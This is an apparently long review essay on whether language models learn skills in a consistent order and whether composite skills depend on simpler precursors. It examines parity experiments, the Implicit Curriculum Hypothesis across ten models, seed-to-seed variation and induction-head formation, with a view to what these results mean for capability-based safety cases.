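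To find out, Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the composite with the parity of bits 5 to 8, a task of the same form that shares nothing with the two-bit tasks. The network learned this task much later than it had learned the composite. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain the original timing, and the network must have made some use of the two-bit parities it had already learned. It still made progress on the unrelated task eventually, so the two-bit parities were helpful but not necessary.

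It is also unclear whether the network combined the two parities or benefited from having already identified bits 1 to 4 as relevant. As a further control, researchers could train the network to report those four bits individually, without computing any parities, and check whether this speeds up learning of the composite just as much.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also showed in simulations that dependences between tasks can override frequency in determining the order of learning. If task 3 needs task 2 and task 2 needs task 1, the network learns task 1 first and task 3 last, even when task 3 is the most common and task 1 the rarest. The researchers built these dependences into the simulation. They regard inferring dependences from learning curves as extremely challenging and do not claim to have solved that problem.

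Another approach is to see whether one model's checkpoints help train a second model. In distillation, researchers train a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Usually the teacher is the finished model, but in progressive distillation the student learns from a series of the teacher's checkpoints. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the task of computing the parity of six particular bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 neurons in its hidden layer, and the student had 100. After a long plateau, the teacher learned the task between roughly 9.7 and 10.8 million steps.

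Panigrahi and colleagues trained the student first on one checkpoint from the beginning, middle or end of this jump, and then on the finished teacher. The student reached 100 per cent accuracy only with the middle checkpoint. At that point the teacher's outputs correlated far more with each of the six relevant bits than with the others, so the student could learn from them which bits mattered. The correlation faded with further training, so the finished teacher's outputs no longer provided this information. They also prove, for a simplified training procedure, that using such a checkpoint reduces the number of examples the student needs.

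Their result is good evidence that the stages of a training run can help another model learn. But the helpful stage was a temporary correlation with single bits, which a tester would be unlikely to list as a skill, and checkpoints a million steps apart could easily have missed it. The teacher also learned the task from the data alone, so the student's extra signal was not the only way to learn it. Panigrahi and colleagues report a similar progression in transformers trained on artificial grammars and on text from Wikipedia and books, in which the teacher's features gradually covered longer stretches of context.

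### Skill graphs and combinations of skills

Some theories assume that skills depend on one another. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) represents training as a graph in which a model learns concepts from pieces of text and skills from concepts. The skills have levels, and a model acquires a skill above the basic level only when it has learned all of that skill's prerequisites on the level below and at least one concept linked to the skill. Clear evidence that a model acquired a skill before one of its prerequisites would therefore contradict the graph.

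Nayak and Varshney use the graph to derive the known rule that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion as their computing budget grows. The derivation relies only on the links between texts and concepts, so it does not support the assumption about prerequisites.

Skill levels are part of Nayak and Varshney's explanation of sudden emergence. They assume that a model can combine two skills if the training text has brought them together often enough and the model has all the prerequisites of both. They also assume that a model able to combine skill A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. As training data grows, more pairs become linked until most skills belong to one connected group, and then the ability to combine them appears abruptly.

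Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reason from scaling laws rather than from an analysis of the training process. These laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data increase. Arora and Goyal relate this error to competence at basic skills and conclude that competence at combinations of these skills emerges at very nearly the same scale as competence at the skills themselves. Nayak and Varshney describe emergence in this theory as gradual, with larger models able to combine more skills before their error rate exceeds a fixed limit.

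Arora and Goyal's theory concerns models of different scales, not successive checkpoints of one model. If it also applies to checkpoints, composite skills should emerge soon after their component skills. Short tests or widely spaced checkpoints could then easily give the wrong order, so if a composite skill appeared slightly before one of its components, that would be weak evidence that it doesn't depend on that component.

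### Predictions that separate the theories

In the table below, A is a skill that emerged early and B is one that emerged late. Researchers could suppress A by removing its examples from the training data or by blocking the part of the network that performs it. Most of the predictions extend results from very small networks to language models, so they are less certain than they may seem from the short entries. Arora and Goyal's theory has no row because it does not address these interventions.

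| Theory | If the data contain more of B | If researchers suppress A | If they train the model directly on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (quanta model) | B emerges earlier and can overtake A | B emerges on time, or earlier if A was competing with it | The model learns B without A |
| Simplicity | B emerges earlier, but needs more examples than A to emerge at the same time | B emerges at about the same time | The model learns B without A, but more slowly than it would learn A |
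| Dependence during learning (staircase functions) | B still tends to follow A | B emerges much later, or not at all during the run | The model learns B slowly or not at all, unless the training also supplies A or a similar signal |
| Strict prerequisites (skill graph) | B always follows A | B never emerges | The model cannot learn B until it has A |

Suppressing A is the best way to tell whether A emerges before B because A is more common or because B depends on it. If A is merely more common, suppressing it should leave B's emergence time unchanged or bring it forward, because A no longer competes for changes to the weights. If B depends on A, suppressing A should delay B. For the plural pair, a researcher could remove ordinary plurals from the training text, keep the capitalised ones, and see when *CHILDREN* emerges. She should replace the removed text with unrelated material that is about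 as common and as hard to learn, because otherwise the reduced competition might speed up the capitalised plural and hide a real dependence.

The competition and prerequisite explanations also predict opposite effects from adding examples of A while keeping the number of B examples fixed. Extra plurals should delay the learning of *CHILDREN* if the two skills compete, but bring it forward if the capitalised form builds on the plain one. Adding examples of B is less informative. If B overtakes A, the strict prerequisite claim is false, but if B still comes second, A may just be easier, or the researcher may have added too few examples.

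Training a model directly on skill B can more easily refute the claim that skill A is a strict prerequisite than establish it. If the model learns both skills, it may have needed A or may have picked it up as a by-product. If it fails to learn B, the training method may be at fault. For example, the network that Abbe and colleagues trained could not learn the ten-input product when trained on it alone, but learned it as the last term of a staircase.

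## Composite tasks and their parts across ten models

The parity and staircase experiments used small networks and artificial problems. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for a common learning order in ten language models trained on ordinary text and code. They call their proposal the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis because such an order would resemble a curriculum that nobody had planned.

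If the hypothesis is correct, composite tasks should emerge after the simpler tasks they are built from. Different models should also learn tasks in a similar order, even if their training data differ. Finally, tasks that produce similar activity inside a model should have similar learning curves, which would let researchers predict one task's curve from the curves of others.

### The tasks and the models

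Liu and colleagues describe a suite of 53 simple tasks and three kinds of composites, 38 in all. The simple tasks include copying a random string, forming plurals, translating single words, naming capital cities, doing sums and answering questions about a short passage. Some, such as choosing the best definition of *mumble* or memorising thirty pairs of words and numbers, come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests for people.

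| Kind of composite | Number | Example | Parts in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form and string operation | 8 | *run* → *RUNNING* | Forming the gerund, capitalising |
| Translation and string operation | 22 | *hello* → *BONJOUR* | Translating into French, capitalising |
| Two string operations | 8 | *AFGHANISTAN* → *a* | Changing to small letters, picking the first letter |

Every composite contains at least one string operation (changing the case of letters, picking out the first or last letter, or writing a word backwards). These operations are awkward for a language model because it often receives a common word as a single token and has to learn separately which letters the word contains. The suite also includes sums with two or three steps, but Liu and colleagues class them as simple tasks. Their comparison of composites with parts therefore does not cover arithmetic, logic or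 reading comprehension.

The models are OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Amber, CrystalCoder, and four sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion. Liu and colleagues followed the Pythia models to 300 billion tokens and the others to about a trillion. Their main results use an absolute threshold of 80 per cent accuracy.

Some of the published numbers don't match. The text refers to nine models where the main table has ten, probably because the other analyses leave out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The appendix lists 48 simple tasks instead of 53, but its comparisons between models use 93 to 107 tasks, more than the 91 in the described suite. The plots for the smallest OLMo 2 model also contain 107 curves. Some of these seem to be combined scores for a group of tasks, such as coreference, shown alongside the scores for each task in it. If the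 rankings include both, these skills have extra weight in the reported correlations.

### The order across models

Copying and simple coreference (working out whom a word like *she* refers to) emerged early in all the models. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by plurals and gerunds, and then by tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. A long tail of harder tasks, including multi-step reasoning and many of the composites, came last.

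Across the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, the Spearman correlation between rankings averaged 0.81. It ranged from 0.64, between the largest OLMo 2 and the smallest Pythia, to 0.93. Liu and colleagues report that every correlation was highly significant, but this shows only that the rankings are related.

Agreement averages 0.82 for the ten pairs of models within a family and 0.81 for the 35 pairs across families, even though models from the same family usually share much of their training data. The Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order, agree with one another no better than other pairs do. A shared sequence of training text therefore cannot be the main reason for the common order.

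Agreement between models seems to depend more on similar ability than on a shared developer or data. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, which came from a different developer and different data, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two larger OLMo 2 models, Olmo 3 and CrystalCoder all have correlations of 0.89 or above with one another. Part of this pattern may come from ties among unlearned tasks, because two models of similar ability will fail many of the same ones.

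### Absolute and relative thresholds

The agreement depends heavily on how researchers define emergence. Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison in their appendix for nine models (36 pairs), under two absolute and two relative thresholds. The last three columns of the table below show averages of their pairwise results for two groups of models. The "later models" are OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Olmo 3 and CrystalCoder. The Pythia models are those with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

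| Threshold | All 36 pairs | Range | Among later models | Among Pythia models | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

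Lucky scores do not explain the agreement under absolute thresholds. On the same 36 pairs, average agreement is 0.82 with a plain 80 per cent threshold and falls only to 0.79 when a model must meet the threshold at three checkpoints in a row.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold while still being practically unable to do the task. They add that a stronger model may never meet the same threshold, but this cannot be right, since any model that reaches its best score has also reached 80 per cent of it.

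If the first point is correct, switching to a relative threshold should reduce agreement most between weak and strong models, because the same relative threshold corresponds to very different levels of accuracy. The results fit this prediction. Average agreement between the later models and the Pythia models falls from 0.79 to 0.35 when the threshold changes from 50 per cent accuracy to 50 per cent of the best score.

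But the agreement among the four later models also falls, from 0.91 to 0.65, so a contrast between weak and strong models cannot be the whole explanation. The early improvements of weak models are also not just noise, because the three Pythia models still agree at 0.81 under the 50 per cent relative threshold, and Amber, which was trained on different data, agrees with each of them at 0.70 or above.

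Ties among failed tasks raise the correlation under absolute thresholds, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. Under a relative threshold, a model passes every task on which it ever scores above zero, so most of these ties disappear and tiny differences between low scores determine how those tasks rank. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing only the tasks that both models learned to 80 per cent. If the correlation stayed near 0.9 for the later models, they would share a real order among the skills they acquire. If it fell sharply, much of the published agreement would be about which tasks the models never learn.

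An absolute threshold is still the better choice for a safety case, because the danger depends on what a model can do rather than how close it is to its own best score. Liu and colleagues also argue that their absolute thresholds are above chance for every task, and that passing one may mark when the necessary computation starts to work inside the model. The 80 per cent threshold is above chance for every task, but the 50 per cent threshold is equal to chance on true-or-false questions.

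### Composites that emerged before their parts

Liu and colleagues report that the composite emerged no earlier than either of its two parts in 54 of 76 cases. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. If the order were random, with no ties, each outcome would occur in about 25 cases. The observed order is clearly not random, but without a placebo check it is unclear how much of the pattern arises because composites are harder.

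It is also unclear what the 76 cases are. Ten models with 38 composites each would give 380. Matching every composite with each of its parts would give 80 pairs, because four composites have three parts. A single pair also could not show a composite ahead of both parts. Although 76 is twice 38, it is not obvious what the doubling represents. The inversion rate of 29 per cent (22 out of 76) is therefore hard to interpret as a share of composites or pairs.

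The inversion rate would probably be higher without the composites that the models never learned, which count as following the expected order by default. Twelve of the 38 composites require writing a whole word backwards. If the models learned none of these twelve and every composite contributes two cases, the twelve would account for 24 of the 54 cases in the expected order. Excluding them would leave 52 cases, of which 22, or 42 per cent, would be inversions.

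Some inversions may result from how the researchers built the composites. One task asks the model to reverse *Afghanistan* and give the first letter of the result. The answer is *n*, the last letter of the original word, so the model does not need to reverse anything. This composite will emerge before reversal in any model that can pick out a last letter but cannot write backwards. In a model that learns to pick out last letters before first letters, it could emerge before both reversal and first-letter selection.

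Another group of composites asks for the first letter of a translation. Given *hello*, the model must answer *b*, for the French *bonjour*. It may succeed even if it would misspell the rest of the word, which exact-match scoring would count as a failure on the translation task. In the Spanish version, the model could answer correctly without translating at all, because *hello* and *hola* begin with the same letter. The rule that accuracy on a composite can't exceed accuracy on its parts therefore doesn't apply to these tasks.

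All three cases where the composite came before both parts involve picking out a first letter, although only seven of the 38 composites include this operation. This suggests a problem with the first-letter test. Its sample question uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words.

Such differences in format can have large effects. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at retrieving the same facts through different kinds of question. The model could complete sentences by step 70,000 and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions by step 99,000, but it could not answer negated multiple-choice questions until step 868,000. Researchers could check the three inversions by testing first letters on single words and seeing whether the part still emerged after the composite.

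A model can also use a skill within a longer solution but fail when asked to use it alone. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) trained three small language models on a synthetic task that combines two operations, F and G. After training on 300 examples, some checkpoints used G successfully in complete solutions but scored near zero on questions that asked for G alone. A tester who relied on those questions would have recorded an inversion and wrongly concluded that the models could not perform G.

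Other inversions may be real, because a model may reach the answer without using the part. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied questions that require two facts, where the first fact is needed to look up the second, and searched the models' internal activity for the intermediate answer. The models sometimes computed it on the way to the final answer and sometimes reached the final answer with no detectable trace of it. If a model can go directly from *hello* to *BONJOUR*, it might learn the capitalised translation without being able to produce the lowercase one.

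If the test of the part was faulty, a better test should remove the inversion, although a developer who used the faulty test would still have been misled. But if the model bypasses the part, a better test will not help, and the precursor claim is false. Liu and colleagues' counts do not show which explanation applies to the 19 cases in which a composite came before one of its parts, so they cannot settle how often the precursor claim fails for simple skills.

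### Predicting learning curves from function vectors

The third prediction of the hypothesis concerns function vectors. A function vector is a list of numbers that summarises a model's internal activity while it carries out a task. To obtain one, researchers give the model a few solved examples of the task, followed by a new question, and record its activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Adding the vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model do the task without any examples, so the vector contains information about the task.

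Liu and colleagues computed a function vector for each task in each of nine models. They then held out one composite task at a time and used kernel ridge regression to predict its accuracy at every checkpoint. This method gives the most weight to the known learning curves of tasks with similar vectors, so the predicted curve for *CHILD* → *children* should resemble those tasks' curves.

The predictions were fairly accurate, with an R² of 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models and an average error in accuracy of about 7 to 20 percentage points. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predicted curve for translating a French word into English capitals was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 points. The reverse task, from English into French capitals, had an R² of only 0.51, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of tasks with closely matching vectors and curves.

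The test was easier than it may seem because the researchers held out only one task at a time. When they removed the task with French words and English capitals, the equivalent task with Spanish words remained. An accurate prediction then shows that two nearly identical tasks have similar learning curves, but not that researchers could predict the curve of an unfamiliar kind of task. Holding out all tasks that end in capitals, or all translations, would be a harder test. Comparing the predictions with a simple baseline, such as the average curve of all other composites, would also help, since most curves start low and rise.

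Liu and colleagues made the test harder in one way, by predicting the composites from simple tasks alone. The average error rose in all nine models, from about 10 points to 24. R² fell less, from an average of 0.75 to 0.69, and rose in two models. This would make sense if the predicted curves had roughly the right shape but were too high, because simple tasks usually reach higher accuracy than composites.

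Liu and colleagues interpret the larger error as a sign of a "composition bottleneck", meaning that a model can have the parts but be unable to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* provides a clear example. After training on F and G separately, all three of its models performed each operation almost perfectly. If the chance of solving a combined problem were the product of the two accuracies, they would have solved nearly all of them, but they solved none of 150 new ones, even with 64 attempts at each.

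The larger error could also arise because errors on the parts accumulate even without a bottleneck, or because leaving out the other composites removes the tasks most similar to the held-out one. Comparing composite accuracy with the product of the parts' accuracies would show how much of the shortfall needs another explanation.

The predictions from simple tasks matter more for safety, because a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous skill may be able to test only its harmless components. An average error of 24 points would be too large to support a claim of inability. The direction of the error also matters, since a prediction that is too high could raise a false alarm and one that is too low could make a dangerous model seem safe.

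A more basic problem is that Liu and colleagues built their function vectors only from questions that the model had answered correctly. This may be why the prediction results cover 26 composites instead of 38, since removing the twelve that require writing a whole word backwards leaves 26. Researchers can therefore use the method to reconstruct the learning curve of a composite that the model can already do at least some of the time, but not to forecast a skill it still lacks.

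The choice of layer also makes the link between vectors and composition harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues chose each model's layer partly by how well they could reconstruct a composite task's vector from the vectors of its parts. This was reasonable, but it makes it less surprising that the chosen vectors reflect how the tasks were built. The stated criteria did not include the learning curves, so the choice of layer does not directly explain why the predictions succeeded.

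### Difficulty and scope

All the tasks in the suite are harmless, and most are easy for a person. The answers are usually a word, a letter or a number, and the composites have at most three steps. A cyberattack could take hundreds of steps, and an attacker who fails at one can often try something else. There may be more ways around a missing skill in a cyberattack than in writing *CHILDREN*, so the inversion rate for simple composites is a poor guide to the rate for dangerous tasks.

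The suite is also hard to use with very small models. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reused it in *Logic Before Language* to compare four ways of pretraining a model with 254 million parameters, but kept only the 17 tasks on which accuracy reached 80 per cent. Fully replicating the learning order would require larger models, and preferably composites that combine skills other than string operations. For example, researchers could test whether a model learns to extract two numbers from a passage and to add two numbers before it can do both together. They would know the parts of such a task because they designed it, and the result would be more relevant to the kinds of reasoning that safety cases discuss.

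## Whether the order repeats across seeds, sizes and training data

Liu, Sun and colleagues found a similar learning order in ten models, but they had only one training run of each. Other researchers have repeated runs with different random seeds to find out how much of the order is due to chance. The first groups to do this used small models and tests of English grammar. These tests weren't made by chaining simpler ones, so they can show whether a learning order repeats, but not whether models learn a composite skill after its component skills.

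### Grammar tests on small models

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. One sentence in each pair contains an error, such as "This car had talked to Bell" instead of "Galileo had talked to Bell". The model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

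"The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models" (Choshen et al., 2022) trained four copies of a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from different seeds. At each checkpoint, it measured each model's accuracy on 67 grammar tests and correlated the scores between models. The four copies agreed very closely from about 10,000 steps onwards. A larger GPT-2 learned at a different speed, so the paper compared it with the small ones at points where both predicted unseen text equally well, and found correlations above 0.9. Fully trained models of other kinds correlated with the small ones at 0.6 to 0.8. Changing the training text, for example from Wikipedia and books to film subtitles, lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did, although this effect shrank as training went on.

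The networks' scores could be highly correlated just because some tests are easier for any program. To check this, Choshen and colleagues included a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in a corpus. Its strengths and weaknesses differed from those of the neural networks even when its average score was similar, so test difficulty alone does not explain the agreement among the networks.

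However, these correlations compare accuracies at one moment, not emergence times. Suppose one model scores 79 and 81 per cent on two tests and another scores 81 and 79. The difference hardly affects a correlation over 67 tests, but if a skill counts as learned at 80 per cent, each model has learned a skill the other lacks.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models on the same Wikipedia text from different seeds and gave each one 96 short tests, most of them on grammar, every 100 steps. All 48 models ended above chance on 64 of the tests. For each model, the researchers ranked these 64 by the number of steps the model took to reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743.

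This relative threshold works badly on two-choice tests. A model that ends at 55 per cent needs only 49.5 per cent to pass, which it can reach by guessing. The resulting noise may have lowered the correlation of 0.743, so the true order could be more stable than it appears.

Evanson and colleagues also asked whether models start learning the later skills only after mastering the earlier ones. Performance on 95 per cent of the tests, including those that took longest to learn, was already improving within the first 300 steps. The skills therefore emerged in order because the models learned them at different speeds, not because they had to master one before starting the next. A late skill could still depend on partial progress in an early one.

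Some of the early improvement, though, came from a shortcut rather than the skill the test was meant to measure. Some tests required the model to match a verb to its subject. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose *is* by looking at *lady*, the nearest noun, without working out that *cat* is the subject. This shortcut raised the models' overall score, but the models never rose above chance on sentences with relative clauses when the subject and the nearest noun differed in number.

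Evanson and colleagues then compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses, and 46 of the 48 models passed 55 per cent accuracy on the matching verb tests in the same order. If each model's order were random, only about eight would have done so. But the shortcut means that the models and the children had not learned the same third skill. Simple sentences are also more common and less complex than nested ones, and Evanson and colleagues could not tell which difference explained the order. The two exceptions show that the order of just three skills can vary when only the seed changes.

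### Models of different sizes at equal perplexity

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of much larger models, six OPT models from Meta that range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A large model reaches a given perplexity after fewer training tokens than a small one.

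Xia and colleagues concluded that language models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that perplexity indicates how far along they are. At equal perplexity, models of different sizes had about the same average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. On six tasks where performance seems to jump as models get larger, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. After a tenth of its training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on some tokens, and the larger models had also stopped improving on them.

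For skills, this conclusion goes beyond the main evidence, which is an average over 74 tasks. Two models that had each learned a different half of the tasks would have the same average. Results for individual tasks still roughly followed perplexity, but fluctuated much more.

Xia and colleagues also found an exception in texts they generated by combining a small and a large model. The small model assigned these texts a higher probability than the large one did. The texts were grammatical but often made little sense. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting them throughout training, whereas the larger models eventually got worse, so models with equal perplexity do not make identical predictions. Xia and colleagues add that the link between perplexity and task performance may be weaker when models are trained on different data.

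### Shared text statistics as an explanation

All these models learned to predict English text, which alone might give them a common order. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models with different seeds on differently shuffled text. They tracked the models' predictions for a million tokens, each in its own context, over 222 checkpoints. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to the curve for the same token in another run than to 99.93 per cent of the curves for other tokens. Curves for the same token also often rose and fell suddenly at the same points in training.

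The models learned common tokens earlier and more reliably than rare ones. After 100 steps they produced almost nothing but *the*, commas and full stops. By 1,000 steps their predictions mostly reflected word frequency. Later predictions resembled those of models that count sequences of two words, then three, four and five.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether this pattern extends to other kinds of network. Their 1,418 checkpoints came from transformers of up to 12 billion parameters and from small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without a transformer's attention. At each checkpoint they tried to predict the probability that the model gave to a word from three simple quantities:

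- how common the word is
- how often it follows the previous four words
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it

At its best, this prediction explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in a model's log probabilities for words, depending on the model. Every model relied first on word frequency and then increasingly on longer phrases, although the timing differed. Michaelov and colleagues also trained the three designs on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher.

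These results fit the idea that a common order comes from common text statistics. The three designs work very differently inside, and the most obvious thing they share is the task of predicting text. The results also barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues counted words and phrases in a different corpus from the one the model had trained on. Two large collections of English evidently have such similar statistics that models learn much the same things first from either. A skill order that repeats across models trained on different data is therefore weaker evidence of prerequisites than it seems.

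The figure of 98 per cent applies only to an early stage of training, when models predict words mostly by how common they are. Afterwards the three quantities explained less of the variation, though still at least half. The drop was largest in the largest Pythia models, and it happened as these models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The unexplained part may therefore include much of what makes a model capable. Text statistics can account for a shared order among early, simple skills, but these results don't show whether they also account for the order of later ones.

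Chang and colleagues argue that some learning depends on earlier learning. They shuffled the text, so each model read the same mixture at every stage of training. Yet predictions for some tokens changed suddenly at about the same point in all five runs, so the cause must lie in the state that the model and its optimiser had reached rather than in the data.

This reasoning is sound, but that state need not include any other skill. Deep linear networks and the Domino effect show that skills can take off suddenly and in a fixed order without depending on one another. These changes are therefore consistent with prerequisites but do not establish them. Chang and colleagues leave identifying particular dependencies to future work.

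### Skills that appear in some seeds only

Results for individual skills are less consistent. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and a cluster that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

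Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs with Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. All of them learned it when the share was above 20 per cent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it reliably at 10 per cent. The copies shared most of their starting weights, so fully separate pretraining runs might vary more.

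The copies' error on the training mixture did not split into clusters, so a developer who looked only at this overall error could not have told which copies had the skill. For OPT, however, perplexity was a good guide to average performance. Both results can be true, because average performance across many skills can be smooth and predictable even if each skill appears partly by chance.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports similar variation across ten seeds of the smaller Pythia models. One task was to complete a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs of each size learned it, but at widely varying points in training. This result comes from a single prompt. When tested on several prompts, only seven of the ten runs at 410 million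 parameters could do the task every time.

The researchers also trained small transformers on 16 parity rules, each of which used three of 16 input bits. The rules were equally common and none built on another, so neither the data nor the structure of the task favoured a particular order. The order in which the models learned the rules varied by chance from seed to seed.

The timing of other abilities varies little between seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examined induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. In each of six training configurations, they emerged at nearly the same point in three runs with different seeds. Three runs could easily miss an occasional failure, but they would probably have revealed variation as wide as that in the Pythia models.

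The difference may arise because chance matters most for skills near the limit of what a model can learn. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, success became more reliable as they enlarged the model or added relevant data. If so, learning order is least reliable when models first become able to acquire a dangerous skill, which is when it matters most to a safety case.

Chance can also make one skill look like a prerequisite for another. Suppose the model learns an easy skill A in 90 per cent of training runs and a harder skill B in 30 per cent. The table compares how the runs would divide if the two skills were independent with how they would divide if B required A.

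| Skills in the finished model | Independent skills | B requires A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 27% | 30% |
| A only | 63% | 60% |
| B only | 3% | 0% |
| Neither | 7% | 10% |

Only runs with B but not A contradict the prerequisite claim, and they are rare even if the skills are independent. In that case, a researcher with ten runs would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing none, and might conclude that B requires A. She would learn more from the runs that lack A. If the skills are independent, 30 per cent of these should have B, so the chance that ten such runs would all lack B is only about 3 per cent. But she would need to train about 100 models to get ten that lack A. Zhao and colleagues trained enough models for this, but they trained a separate set for each synthetic task, so their results don't show whether one skill accompanies another.

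### Outlier runs and claims about every model

In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of repeated runs of the same model size on four benchmarks. Of the 50 runs, they identified two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both scored unusually badly, and they were the only runs in which the training error suddenly spiked. Statistics of their weights began to diverge from those of the other runs well before their scores fell. However, these statistics could not have served as an early warning, because they reliably predicted final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

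An outlier is a counterexample to a precursor claim only if it fails the easier skill and passes the harder one. A model that does badly at everything is consistent with the claim. An unstable run might produce a counterexample by damaging the easier skill more than the harder one, so researchers should test outliers on both skills instead of discarding them as failed runs.

A low average score is a poor guide to which skills a run lacks. Seven runs could complete a repeated sequence every time. Judging by the seed numbers, these included seed 4, one of the two outliers, but not seeds 2 and 8, which were not outliers.

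Ordinary runs with the same score can also get different questions right. van der Wal and colleagues compared different runs' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, using a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5, even though the runs had similar accuracy. A safety case that relies on a model being unable to answer particular questions therefore can't safely rely on results from another run of the same model.

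Finding no exceptions in a small number of runs does not show that exceptions are rare. If none of ten independent runs has B without A, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 50 runs the limit is about 6 per cent. These limits apply only to further runs of the same training procedure, so testing more seeds does not show whether the order would hold for a model with a different design or different data.

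A developer can check its own training records for spikes, so it could restrict the claim to models that trained smoothly. This would be fair only if it set the condition before looking at the results. But the condition would exclude only seeds 3 and 4. Seeds 2 and 8 could not perform the skill reliably either, yet they had ordinary benchmark scores and no spikes, so the developer would have to test the skill directly to find this out.

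## Evidence from inside the network: which circuits form first and which are needed

Learning curves show when skills appear, but not whether a model uses one skill to perform another. Developmental interpretability looks for more direct evidence by studying how a network's internal mechanisms form during training. Researchers apply methods designed for analyzing finished models to a series of checkpoints to find circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation. If the circuit for a harder skill takes its input from the circuit for an easier one, the harder skill depends on the easier one in that network.

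### The wiring of an induction head

The induction heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence are the best-known example. Suppose a text mentions *Ada Lovelace*, and *Ada* appears again later. If each name is a single token, the model can predict *Lovelace* in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from *Lovelace* to the token before it, and records at the position of *Lovelace* that this token was *Ada*.
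2. When the model reaches the second *Ada*, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches, which is the position of *Lovelace*.
3. The induction head copies *Lovelace* towards the output, which makes it more probable as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the two positions initially share no information. The later head has nothing to match until the early layer has recorded *Ada* at the position of *Lovelace*. Researchers can therefore identify this dependence from how the heads are connected, without relying on the order in which they formed.

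Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the heads formed in their models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. At earlier checkpoints, the models gained nothing from having seen a sequence before. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window, and the training loss (the prediction error that training reduces) showed a small bump.

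This coincidence does not prove that the heads caused the improvement. The survey points out that ablating (disabling) a head in the finished model shows only whether the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not whether the capability could have developed without it.

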